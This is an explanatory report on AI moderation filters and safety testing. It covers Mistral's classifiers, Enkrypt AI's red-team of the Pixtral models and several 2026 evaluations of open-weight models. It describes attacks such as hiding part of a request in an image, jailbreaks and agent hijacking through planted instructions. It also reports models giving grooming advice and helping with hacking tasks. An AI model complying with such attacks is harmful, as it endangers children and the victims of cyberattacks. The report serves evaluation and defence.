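Mistral now recommends a simpler way to use its classifier, called custom guardrails. The customer adds thresholds to an ordinary chat request, and Mistral's servers compare the scores with them. Mistral AI gives an example in which the customer sets a threshold of 0.1 for both sexual content and self-harm. The call goes like this:

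1. The customer's software sends the user's message to Mistral along with the two thresholds.
2. Before the chat model receives the message, mistral-moderation-2603 scores it. In the example, it gets 0.3 for sexual content and 0.05 for self-harm.
3. The self-harm score is under its threshold, but 0.3 is above 0.1, and one violation is enough to block the request.
4. Mistral returns error 403, the standard web code for a forbidden request, together with the scores. The chat model never writes a reply, so the customer's software has to decide what to show the user.

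A threshold of 0.1 is strict. If the customer had chosen 0.5, the same message would have gone through.

Customers could leave some categories unblocked without realizing it. A threshold of 1 disables a category, and in Mistral's sample response, violence and hate both have a threshold of 1.0, although the sample request doesn't include either one. If the live service works the same way, a customer who sets thresholds for two categories gets no blocking in the other nine. Another setting, block_on_error, makes Mistral block the request if the moderation service fails. When it is off, the request presumably goes to the chat model unchecked.

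Mistral has deprecated safe_prompt and recommends custom guardrails instead. This is clearly an improvement in some ways, because customers can choose categories and thresholds rather than rely on four vague sentences. But custom guardrails check only inputs, whereas the safety prompt could make the model's answer more cautious. If a customer switches, a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question will reach the user unless the customer checks outputs separately.

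Mistral's custom guardrails are off by default, as its safety prompt was. They apply only if the customer declares them, either in each request or once for an agent, whose conversations then inherit them.

### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Thresholds are hard to choose because harmful requests are usually rare. Suppose a hypothetical service gets a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would then block 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

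Suppose a moderation filter receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 900 harmful requests and misses 100. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so only about 8% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

The customer can move the threshold, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. The table adds a stricter and a looser setting, also with invented error rates.

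| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 97%, 3% false alarms | 970 | 30 | 29,970 | 3% |
| Middle: catches 90%, 1% false alarms | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Loose: catches 70%, 0.1% false alarms | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41% |

The best setting depends on how much a false alarm harms the user. If the user only has to rephrase a question, the strict setting may be fine. If the company closes accounts after one flag, even the loose setting would mostly punish innocent users.

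Because F1 scores depend on the mix of requests, the middle filter would score 0.94 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but 0.15 on the million requests above. Safety benchmarks usually contain a far higher share of harmful material than a typical product's traffic, so a customer can't work out from their scores how many harmless requests a filter will block.

The model behind the filter may still refuse some of the 100 requests the filter misses. A model that refuses 90% of them answers ten, while one that refuses only 30% answers seventy. The real numbers may well be higher, since wording that gets past the filter may also get past the model. Optional filters therefore matter most for lightly moderated models, but those models also refuse the fewest of the requests a filter misses.

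### Images, missing categories and self-hosted copies

Mistral's moderation service classifies only text, so it can miss a harmful request placed inside a picture or one made by combining a picture with a caption that looks innocent on its own. This gap matters for models that accept images, such as the Pixtral models that outside testers examined in 2025.

None of the eleven categories is specifically about child sexual exploitation, CBRN weapons or misinformation, either. The classifier may catch much of the first two under sexual content, crime or dangerous behavior. But a publisher of adult fiction would have to disable the sexual category or set a very high threshold for it, and couldn't keep a separate filter on for sexual content about children. The crime category might still catch some of this material, but it isn't clear how reliably. Cohere's contextual mode handles this case better,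 at least as written, because it instructs the model to allow sexual content in general but refuse child sexual abuse material.

Self-hosted copies of a model don't call the service by default. An operator could write software that sends every message to Mistral for checking, but many organisations run their own models to keep users' messages on their own systems. A remote filter is little use to them, even if they want one.

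### Shieldstral, a filter that customers can download

In August 2026, Mistral released a classifier that runs on the customer's own hardware. According to its model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, it has about 3 billion parameters, checks both text and images, and has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It fits on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Mistral's documentation, *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), still lists it as a public preview.

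Shieldstral has no fixed categories. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that no single list can be right for every product, since the same text can be fine in a tool for cybersecurity researchers and harmful on a mental health platform. Instead, the operator writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes violence, and adds an instruction about the context and how strict to be. Shieldstral reads these together with the content, and the software works out how strongly the model favors "yes" over "no" as its next word:

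score = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

Here y and n are the model's raw values for "yes" and "no". If they are equal, the score is 0.5, which is also the default threshold.

The threshold matters most in borderline cases. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* gives the example of a user of a children's education platform who asks for a scary story about monsters that eat people. The operator wants to know whether the result could be inappropriate for children under 10. Shieldstral scores the request 0.531, so the software flags it at a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 but lets it through at 0.7.

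Mistral's researchers trained Shieldstral to tell similar harms apart so that it could follow new policies. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of about 54 million examples. Many pair a harmful text with two questions, one about a harm it contains and one about a related harm it doesn't. The correct answer is "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, so the model can't get both right just by detecting that the text is harmful.

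This training seems to have made a large difference. On a set of unfamiliar policies that the researchers used during development, the base model flagged nothing. Training on public safety data alone gave an F1 score of 61.1%, and adding the generated pairs raised it to 84.4%.

The researchers compared the finished model with other downloadable classifiers:

| Test | Shieldstral's F1 score (%) | Selected competitor's F1 score (%) |
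|---|---|---|
| Text safety, average | 84.9 | 84.9 (gpt-oss-safeguard-20b) |
| Images and text, average | 83.8 | 77.6 (OmniGuard) |
| Unfamiliar policies | 91.3 | 94.1 (gpt-oss-safeguard-20b) |

These are strong results for such a small model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is nearly seven times as large and is slower because it reasons at length before each answer. But Mistral's own researchers ran the comparison, and language models wrote and checked the examples in the unfamiliar-policy test, so those examples may be tidier than real messages. Shieldstral is also weaker in some areas than its averages suggest. On toxic prompts in 28 languages, it scored 70.3%, compared with 83.9% for OpenAI's classifier and 86.1% for a 4-billion-parameter one from Nvidia. Mistral warns in the model card that Shieldstral can be less reliable on very long documents and on encoded or transliterated text.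 People trying to get around a filter are especially likely to use encoded text.

Operators who write their own policies can also forget to include a harm. Mistral gives the example of a message that insults someone and hints that they will get hurt. Shieldstral scores it 0.998 for harassment, 0.798 for threats, and 0.007 for hate speech against a protected group. All three scores are reasonable, but an operator who asked only about hate speech would let the message through. *SingGuard (2026)* describes another classifier of this kind and acknowledges that it may label content safe if the active policy doesn't cover the risk. Operators can reduce this danger by listing many harms in one broad question, but they still have to think of each one.

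Shieldstral lets self-hosting organisations filter text and images without sending them to Mistral. Mistral offers no hosted version, so customers of its hosted models would have to run Shieldstral themselves. It also doesn't prevent deliberate misuse of a downloaded chat model, since someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to install it.

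## What did the 2025 red-team report on Mistral's Pixtral models find?

Two of Mistral's Pixtral models gave harmful responses to 68% of the test prompts in Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report*. Enkrypt AI, a US company that tests AI systems and sells safeguards for them, published the report on 8 May 2025. It calculated that the models were 60 times as likely as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce child sexual exploitation material, and 18 to 40 times as likely to produce dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or hazards.

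These ratios are unreliable. The ratio of 60 probably depends on about five harmful responses from each rival model, and the two CBRN figures are hard to reconcile. But the gap between Mistral's models and the others is so large that chance or loose scoring probably doesn't explain all of it. The cause of the weakness is much less clear. It could be too little refusal training, a lack of filters, or a specific problem with images.

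Enkrypt AI tested Pixtral-12B and version 25.02 of Pixtral-Large, which has 124 billion parameters. Both models accept images and text and answer in text. Amazon's Bedrock service had offered that version of Pixtral-Large for only a month, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Pixtral Large 25.02* (2025).

### How Enkrypt AI ran the test

Enkrypt AI wrote 500 prompts about CSEM and 200 about CBRN. The CSEM prompts covered sexual text about minors, descriptions of abuse material, blackmail, and grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. The company then turned each prompt into an image paired with text, so that the image carried part of the instruction. Enkrypt AI (2025) explained in its press release that the visible prompt then contains no obvious warning signs, so it could get past traditional safety filters.

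Human reviewers helped assess the responses, and Enkrypt AI calculated an attack success rate from their judgements. For CSEM, the reviewers looked for open compliance, suggestive language and "failure to disengage", so a model that kept discussing the subject without giving any real help might have counted as unsafe. For CBRN, they considered the quality and relevance of each response and whether it might violate a policy. The company doesn't say how many reviewers it used, how often they agreed, or whether any had expertise in weapons. The CBRN result is therefore better evidence that the models would answer than that their answers would have worked.

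The models produced only text in these tests, but the term CSEM covers text as well as images. Mistral AI's public commitment, *Child abuse prevention*, applies it to grooming text, sexual extortion text and text that promotes sexual interest in children.

Enkrypt AI published one partly redacted example from each category. In the CSEM example, both Pixtral models gave detailed suggestions that could help someone groom a child. They also said that such acts are illegal and described the information as educational. Evidently, they had been trained to add a warning when answering this kind of request, but not to refuse it. A tester who counted warnings as refusals would have scored both responses as safe.

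### The arithmetic behind the 60

Enkrypt AI's report charts attack success rates, but its text doesn't include a CSEM rate for either Pixtral model or any rate for GPT-4o or Claude. The estimates below are inferences from the numbers in the text.

Suppose that the 68% pools all 700 prompts.

- 68% of 700 prompts is 476 successful attacks.
- 90% of the 200 CBRN prompts, the rate that Enkrypt AI gives for that category, is 180.
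- That leaves 296 successes among the 500 CSEM prompts, or about 59%.
- One-sixtieth of 59% is about 1%, or five successes in 500 for each rival model.

Because the rival has so few successes, small changes in its results shift the ratio a lot. The table keeps Pixtral's estimated rate at 59.2% and varies only the rival's.

| Rival's successes in 500 | Rival's rate | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
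|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 99 | 58.6 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 59 | 58.2 |
| 7 | 1.4% | 42 | 57.8 |
| 12 | 2.4% | 25 | 56.8 |

If a rival model had given two fewer harmful responses, Enkrypt AI could have announced a ratio of about 100. Even if the prompts were a random sample of such attacks, five successes in 500 would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.3% and 2.3%, which corresponds to ratios between about 180 and 25.

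The gap in percentage points barely changes, so it summarizes the result better. On these estimates, the attack worked more than half the time on the Pixtral models and about 1% of the time on the rivals.

Enkrypt AI may have calculated the 68% differently. If it gave the CSEM and CBRN rates equal weight, the CSEM rate would be 46%, and each rival would have had about four successes. The company is also unclear about which model the ratio of 60 describes, applying it to both Pixtral models in its summary but to Pixtral-Large alone in its findings. If the ratio is right for Pixtral-Large, the rivals' rates were at most 1.7%, or about eight successes in 500, because Pixtral-Large can't have failed more than 100% of the time.

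It is a little odd that GPT-4o and Claude have the same ratio, because on the pooled estimate a sixth successful attack would have lowered either model's ratio from 59 to 49. Either the two models had equal or nearly equal results, or Enkrypt AI combined them.

### Two ratios for CBRN

Enkrypt AI reports in its summary that the Pixtral models produced CBRN content at 40 times the rivals' rate, but its findings give a figure of 18 times for Pixtral-Large. Its introduction and press release give a range of 18 to 40 times without explaining it.

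Rounding can't explain the difference between a ratio of 18 and a ratio of 40. If Pixtral-Large answered 90% of the CBRN prompts, and this was 18 times the rivals' rate, then the rivals answered 5%, or ten of the 200. A model with 40 times that rate would have to answer 200% of the prompts, which is impossible. For the ratio to be 40, the rivals could have answered only four or five prompts.

The range may arise because one rival answered ten prompts and the other four or five, but Enkrypt AI applies both the 18 and the 40 to GPT-4o and Claude together. Either way, the ratio depends on a handful of responses, as it does for CSEM.

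The company is also inconsistent about what it tested. It calls the comparison model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in most places, but "claude-3-sonnet", an older and less capable model, in part of the summary. It describes the CBRN prompts as covering chemistry, biology, radiology and nuclear science in the methods, but chemistry, biology and cybersecurity in the findings. If some of the 200 prompts were about hacking, the 90% isn't purely a CBRN result.

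These may just be editing mistakes. Parts of the report look reused, such as a description of audio attacks, even though the models tested take only text and images. But the mistakes affect the comparison model, the subject of the test and the headline ratio, so quoting the CBRN ratios without a warning would be unwise.

### Were the optional safeguards on?

Enkrypt AI accessed Pixtral-Large through AWS Bedrock and Pixtral-12B through Mistral's platform. Customers had to add any optional safeguards themselves: Bedrock Guardrails on AWS, and the safety prompt or moderation service on Mistral's platform. Enkrypt AI doesn't say whether it used any of them.

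An ordinary request to either service would therefore have reached the model without these optional safeguards. Enkrypt AI probably sent ordinary requests, because it recommends guardrails as a remedy and doesn't mention bypassing any. If so, the test measured how well the models resisted attacks without the safeguards.

This result suggests that application makers would have a lot to catch if they set the limits, as Mensch argues they should, but it doesn't refute his argument. A company that put Pixtral into a product without changing any settings would have had little protection against this attack.

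The test also doesn't show that a well-chosen filter would have failed. Hiding part of a request in an image is a problem for filters that check only the user's text, as Mistral's moderation service does. But the harmful answers were ordinary text, which an output filter could have checked, and Enkrypt AI doesn't report trying one.

The comparison with GPT-4o and Claude is harder to interpret. Enkrypt AI doesn't say how it accessed those models, but their weights aren't public, so it must have used a hosted service. If that service had its own filters, the test compared Pixtral with a rival model plus filters. That is a fair comparison for a business choosing between hosted services, because it would get the filters too, but it is weaker evidence about which company had trained its model better to refuse.

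The results don't directly describe downloaded copies either, but without a host's filters those would probably comply at least as often.

### Images, plain requests and other open models

Enkrypt AI doesn't report sending the same requests as plain text, which makes it hard to tell whether Pixtral was a lightly moderated release. If the model reliably refused typed requests and failed only when an image carried part of the request, that would suggest that Mistral's refusal training didn't extend to images. Failures on plain text would suggest that Mistral did little refusal training at all.

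Some evidence suggests that images weren't the only problem. Mistral Large 2 scored far below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Cohere's safety test, which used plain text requests. AWS says that Pixtral Large maintains the text capabilities of Mistral Large 2, so it may well have inherited that model's permissiveness. But on Cohere's test, Mistral's model was less than three times as likely as Claude to give an unsafe response. The two tests used different prompts and covered different harms, so their ratios needn't match. The difference still shows that it would be misleading to describe Mistral's models as 60 times less safe in general.

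The comparison may also depend on how Enkrypt AI developed its prompts. If its staff adjusted them until they worked on Pixtral and then ran them unchanged on GPT-4o and Claude, those models would have had an unfair advantage. Both published examples pair the image with identical text, so the whole test may depend heavily on one technique. Enkrypt AI has understandably kept the full set of prompts private, so outsiders can't check how varied or realistic they were, or how many times the company tried each one.

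The report doesn't compare Pixtral with any other open-weight model, so it can't establish that Mistral was unusually careless among companies that release their weights. Harshangi (2025), Enkrypt AI's chief technology officer, wrote in *Multimodal AI at Risk* that the risks "aren't unique to Mistral" and reflect broader concerns about models that handle several kinds of media.

Enkrypt AI also had a commercial reason to publish alarming results. Its Enkrypt AI listing on Amazon's marketplace offers red-teaming, guardrails, safety alignment and compliance monitoring. The report's checklist for customers recommends continuous red-teaming, guardrails, safety training and monitoring, which is nearly the same list. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and a company that sells red-teaming presumably has some skill at it. It does give readers a reason to prefer the underlying rates to the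 ratios that the company chose to promote. (The software company Anaconda has since acquired Enkrypt AI, according to a banner above Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal AI poses new safety risks, creates CSEM and weapons info* (2025).)

These limits make the size of the gap uncertain, but the basic finding holds. Most of the CSEM attacks succeeded against Mistral's models as Enkrypt AI accessed them. GPT-4o and Claude resisted nearly all of the attacks, so a company could build a service that withstood them.

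### How Mistral, Thorn and AWS replied

A Mistral spokesperson told Euronews that the company had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the results in detail, as Davies reported in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*. The spokesperson called red-teaming in this area essential and said, "we are partnering with Thorn on the topic." The reply, as quoted, didn't dispute the numbers or mention the CBRN results.

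A spokesperson for Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, told Davies that it was not currently working with Mistral on red-teaming, although the two were in discussions. Thorn had a broader partnership with Mistral, so Mistral's statement may have been loosely worded rather than invented. But it gave the false impression that outside experts were already helping to test the company's models for this problem.

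The only record of a reply from AWS seems to be one line in ITEdgeNews' *Enkrypt AI releases major safety report exposing novel multimodal attack*. The line paraphrases AWS as emphasising collaboration on safety measures to protect users, but it doesn't quote AWS or mention any change to Bedrock. Much of the article reads like a pitch from Enkrypt AI to journalists, so even the paraphrase may not have come directly from AWS.

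### Mistral's child-safety commitment

Mistral had already promised to do this kind of testing. In April 2024, Thorn and another nonprofit, All Tech Is Human, launched an initiative to prevent people from using generative AI to sexually harm children, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025). Mistral joined, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies.

In its commitment, Mistral AI says it will stress-test its models for CSEM in a structured and consistent way, and will assess them and mitigate any problems before hosting them. It also promises to check inputs and outputs for abusive content and to add a child-safety section to its model cards, the documents that describe each model. It is more cautious about the broader principles, which it says it "will work towards implementing".

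Five months after the Pixtral report, Thorn published a detailed account of each company's progress, also titled *Safety by Design*. In it, Portnoff and Simpson (2025) cover April 2024 to April 2025. They relied on what the companies told them and did not audit it.

Mistral told Thorn that it had assessed 100% of newly hosted models for CSEM before making them available. This should include both Pixtral models, since they came out in September and November 2024, according to Mistral AI's *Pixtral 12B* and *Pixtral Large*. If its answer was accurate, Mistral tested both models for CSEM before releasing them. The tests may have missed requests made partly through images, or they may have found a weakness that Mistral considered acceptable. Portnoff and Simpson don't give the test results or the standard for passing, so the 100% figure shows only that Mistral ran some kind of assessment.

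Those assessments were automated and used both Mistral's own data and data from outside suppliers. The company also reported systematic internal red-teaming, but no comprehensive external red-teaming. Google told Thorn that it had developed more than 19,000 adversarial prompts for its child-safety tests and used them to evaluate over 700,000 responses in 2024, but Mistral gave no equivalent figures.

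Mistral also reported using its own classifiers to flag rule-breaking text and images that users sent to models on its cloud service. Enkrypt AI accessed Pixtral-12B through Mistral's platform, so these classifiers may well have processed its attacks. If so, they either missed many of the attacks or flagged them without stopping the response. Mistral couldn't tell Thorn how many CSEM prompts it had detected, because it was still auditing its text content.

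Portnoff and Simpson list several promises Mistral hadn't yet kept. It didn't check the outputs of its cloud models for CSEM. Such checks might have caught the text responses in Enkrypt AI's test. It also hadn't added a child-safety section to its model cards or assessed the older models it still hosted. Mistral said it was waiting for the final details of the EU's AI Act before settling its approach to testing and model cards.

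For its open models, Mistral relied on users to report problems. Portnoff and Simpson note that it had no measures to prevent or deter people from asking those models for abuse material. They suggest, for example, fine-tuning a model to respond to such requests with prevention messages. This would build a safeguard into the weights, so it would reach people who download the model and never install a filter. It would also be a fairly modest change, since hardly any legitimate product needs a model that helps with grooming.

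### What became of the Pixtral models

According to its model pages, Mistral AI deprecated Pixtral-12B on 2 December 2025 and recommends Ministral 3 14B as its replacement. It deprecated Pixtral-Large on 27 February 2026 in favour of Mistral Medium 3.5. Mistral does not mention safety as a reason on either page. The deprecations came about seven and ten months after Enkrypt AI's report, and both replacements are newer models, so this looks like ordinary turnover.

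Under Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, customers can keep using a deprecated model until its retirement date. AWS has a separate timetable, and its *Mistral AI — Pixtral Large* still lists the model as active, with an end-of-life date no earlier than 8 April 2026. Copies already downloaded will keep working regardless of what either company does.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on the Pixtral models or their replacements. Later company comparisons have been unfavourable to Mistral. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked it last, but that index grades companies' safety practices and doesn't rerun Enkrypt AI's prompts. An exact repeat would need those prompts, which are private, and the same versions of all four models.

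A partial repeat would be much easier. A tester with the Pixtral-12B weights could write new prompts, send each one with and without an image, and run the answers through an output filter. That would show how much of the problem came from the images and how much an optional safeguard could have fixed.

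## How do open-weight models from startups differ in safety tests in late 2026?

Enkrypt AI's Pixtral report compared Mistral with two closed rivals, but not with any other open-weight company. Newer tests use the same requests on models from several such companies, and the results differ widely. In one test from December 2026, a model from the startup Thinking Machines helped with dangerous requests in 3.6% of runs, while one from the Chinese company MiniMax helped in 44.2%.

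Whether a company is a startup or releases weights is therefore a poor predictor of how its models behave by default. Comparing these models with closed ones is harder. Testers often run open-weight models without filters but reach closed models through services that may have several, so differences in the results can reflect both training and filtering.

### Arena's test of 15 open-weight models

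Arena, which grew out of a 2023 research project at the University of California, Berkeley, ranks models by users' blind votes. On 3 December 2026 it released its first safety ranking of AI agents, according to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to run code or send emails.

Arena selected 735 requests that a model should refuse from 180,000 real conversations between users and AI models. The requests involved cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy. Each of the 15 models received each request five times, for 3,675 runs per model and about 55,000 in total. The runs took place in a sandbox with no connection to the internet or real accounts, and other AI models then judged whether the tested model had actually helped.

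On average, the models helped in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines in the US, had the lowest rate, at 3.6%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, had the second lowest, at 8.4%. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest, at 44.2%. The other twelve therefore averaged about 14%.

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Each score would have a margin of error of less than four percentage points even if running a request five times gave Arena no more information than running it once.

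MiniMax advertises M3.1 Flash as a big improvement in agentic tasks, coding and cybersecurity, at a 70% lower cost. A model that is good at completing tasks probably needs more refusal training because it is more useful to criminals. But the safety test score alone doesn't show whether MiniMax chose light moderation, as Nous Research did, or tried to train refusals and did it badly.

A model's first move strongly predicted whether it would help. Models that started by using a tool helped 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that started by writing a reply. If these figures cover all the runs, about half started with a tool. This doesn't prove that making a model write first would make it safer, because an innocent-looking request probably makes a model more likely both to use a tool first and to help.

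In 29.5% of cases, a model used a tool before refusing. The refusal comes too late if the model has already sent a scam email, but the tool use might not matter if the model only opened a file.

The models also helped more often with scams (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%), perhaps because a fraudulent message can look a lot like ordinary marketing.

Of the recent tests, Arena's probably comes closest to measuring default guardrails, because it used real people's requests and apparently added no jailbreaks. But Arena calls the ranking a preview, and no human was there to push back when a model refused. A weak model may also have failed at tasks it was willing to try, which would make it look safer than it is.

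### Why five tries gave 29% and not 56%

Arena also measured the share of requests each model helped with at least once in its five runs. The average was 28.8%, nearly double the rate for a single run. For MiniMax's model it was 68.3%.

If every run had an independent 15% chance of success, the usual calculation for repeated attempts would give a much higher average:

1 − (1 − 0.15)⁵ = 0.56

This formula works for one request with a fixed chance of success. It fails here because 15% is an average over different models and requests, and some combinations are far more likely to succeed than others.

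Differences between models explain only part of the gap. Even if each model had its own fixed rate for every request, and those rates varied as much as Arena's lowest score, highest score and average allow, the formula would still predict about 39%. The same problem appears in the figures for a single model, M3.1 Flash.

| | Helped in a single run | Predicted to help at least once in five | Actually helped at least once in five |
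|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 15% | 56% | 28.8% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 44.2% | 95% | 68.3% |

The rest of the gap must come from differences between requests. For example, a model might always help with 5 requests out of 100, never help with 70, and have a 40% chance of helping with each of the other 25. It would then help in 15% of runs and help at least once with about 28 of the 100 requests, which is very close to Arena's result.

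A model tends to treat the same request the same way each time. When a model helped with a request at least once in five runs, it helped in an average of 2.6 of them. Whether a model refuses therefore depends partly on chance, but mostly on what the user asked for and how they worded it.

This is mildly good news for companies that deploy these models, because someone who simply resends a request will get less than the 56% figure suggests. But testing each request only once would have missed about half of the requests that succeeded within five runs. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in its work on attacks against agents that testing several attempts may give more realistic results.

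In each of Arena's five runs, the user starts again from scratch, so the figures may be too low for a user who keeps arguing after a model refuses. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a study for the technology company Cisco, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of pressure on eight open-weight models. They used both single messages and longer conversations, and found vulnerabilities in all eight.

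### Scale AI's test of cyber misuse

Scale AI, which red-teams models for AI developers, businesses and governments, ran a narrower test in September 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes 1,849 prompts written by people. The prompts, each a single message, covered eight kinds of attacker capability, such as scouting a network and stealing data, and used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the replies and counted a violation if a reply was geared toward attack and specific enough to act on.

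The worst of the six models, an open-weight one, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts (about 814). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%. The best two stayed under 1%.

Oathout and colleagues call the worst performer "the leading open-weight model" without naming it, so it may not come from a startup. Its score is almost the same as MiniMax's in Arena's test, but the two tests used different prompts and counted different things, so the similarity isn't evidence that it was the same model.

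Scale concludes that open-weight models answer much of what frontier models refuse. This seems too broad, because the headline result rests on one model. The 15 open-weight models Arena tested helped with only 11.6% of cyberattack requests on average, and at least two had low rates across the whole test. But Scale's prompts used tactics meant to overcome refusals, so the models Arena tested might have helped much more often with those prompts.

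The 44% is also a poor guide to how serious the violations were. Under Scale's severity rules, working code that scans for weaknesses is a medium-level finding if the user asked to check their own software, but a critical one if the user named a target. A test that counts each as one violation can't distinguish a model that doesn't reliably check intent from one that helps people attack specific victims.

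Some of the closed models' low rates may come from filters on their hosted services, as may also be true of GPT-4o and Claude in the Pixtral test. A downloaded model lacks these filters.

### Bare models and guarded services

For its Safety Index, the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. It does this to simulate how "a motivated actor" could use each model (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026).

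The index, which Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026, combines five evaluations. Four come from public benchmarks, and the company developed the fifth to test whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. The index concentrates on harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and ideological preference. That avoids the problem with Cohere's safety test, where part of the gap between models came from a disagreement about erotica.

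The score is a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with refusals counting for more. The exact weight matters a lot for lightly moderated models. If refusals had two-thirds of the weight, a model that refused 30% of harmful requests and answered 99% of harmless ones would score 53, while a useless model that refused everything would score 67. With equal weights, the first model would score higher, at 64.5 to 50.

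Testing one group with filters and the other without can matter even more. Suppose a closed model and an open model have had equally good refusal training, and each would answer 30 out of 100 harmful requests. The closed model's service has a filter that blocks 80% of the requests the model would have answered, while the open model is tested without one. A tester would record six harmful answers from the closed service and 30 from the open model, so the open model would look five times as dangerous despite equally good training.

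The method still suits the question of what a determined person can get from each model, since that person can run open weights without filters but can't switch off the filters on a closed service. To find out which developer is better at refusal training, a tester needs to test both models without filters, which usually requires the cooperation of the closed model's developer.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a separate chart of open-weight models. Every model on it ran without classifiers, so it is the better chart for comparing startups.

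The companies that supported the list of risks behind the index include Cisco, Scale, another testing company called Gray Swan, and Nous Research, which treats most refusals as failures in its own benchmark. But Nous does want its models to refuse some requests, so its support may be consistent with that approach. This shared support suggests some agreement about the worst harms, even among companies that disagree about how much a model should refuse.

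### US government tests of Chinese models

CAISI had the same problem when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai is hardly a startup any more, since it went public in January, but the test also included models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. (CAISI has since changed its name. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, uses the new one, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

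CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers three safeguard tests that gave strikingly different results for the same model.

The first test used 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and selected the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed.

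The second test had models work as agents on ten tasks that required building exploits, or code that takes advantage of a software flaw. CAISI counted how many steps a model took, up to 300, before it refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. With only ten tasks, a model that refuses up to about a quarter of such tasks could still produce this result by chance. But the result contrasts clearly with the first test, and GLM-5.2 had evidently learned to recognise requests that sound malicious, but not to avoid building exploits.

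A better rule would be hard to set, because security researchers also build exploits and couldn't use a model for that work if it refused every such task. The result shows that a low score on plainly malicious requests doesn't prove a model won't help an attacker, since the attacker can leave the malicious part out of the request.

The third test consisted of sensitive questions about biology. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models did, but far more than the US models did. CAISI scored the answers for completeness and detail, but did not check their accuracy.

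CAISI downloaded all the Chinese models and ran them with no added filters, so comparing them with one another is a fair test of their training. It tested Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 with their public safeguards on, including specialised classifiers where the developer used them, so comparing the Chinese models with these US models doesn't isolate the effect of training. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models much better, or the classifiers may account for most of the difference. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's own service could give different results from the copy it tested.

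In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 alongside US models. They switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to compare the models' capabilities. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The test doesn't show that Kimi K3 refused less than its US rivals, because the US models were also less likely to refuse with their safeguards off.

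The same test indicates how much harm an agent with few refusals could do. Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. Still, this ability is far more useful to a criminal than the written answers that worried people about Mistral 7B in 2023.

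Kimi K3.1 Pro's good result in Arena's test doesn't contradict this. It is a later version, so Moonshot may have changed its training. Also, Arena's requests were ones that a model should refuse, whereas exploit-building tasks may look like legitimate security work.

DeepSeek V4 did worse than GLM-5.2 on the biology questions, answering them more often. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a separate study from the nonprofit FAR.AI, found DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards brittle against adversarial prompts about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

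Other CAISI results on these companies don't measure whether models refuse harmful requests. In its main evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) measured capability and cost, and put the model about eight months behind the leading US ones. Its evaluation of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking included a censorship test, in which the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when it was asked in Chinese, and 7% in English. A model that is heavily censored on political topics can still help someone write malware.

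CAISI also tests agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads while working for someone else. CAISI had earlier found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to this than leading US models. GLM-5.2 did better and resisted all 31 public attacks that CAISI tried, but it held out for less time than closed US models when an automated system kept searching for new attacks. These attacks target the user, so even a customer who wants a model with no refusals has a reason to care about the result.

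### Attempts to separate the model from its filters

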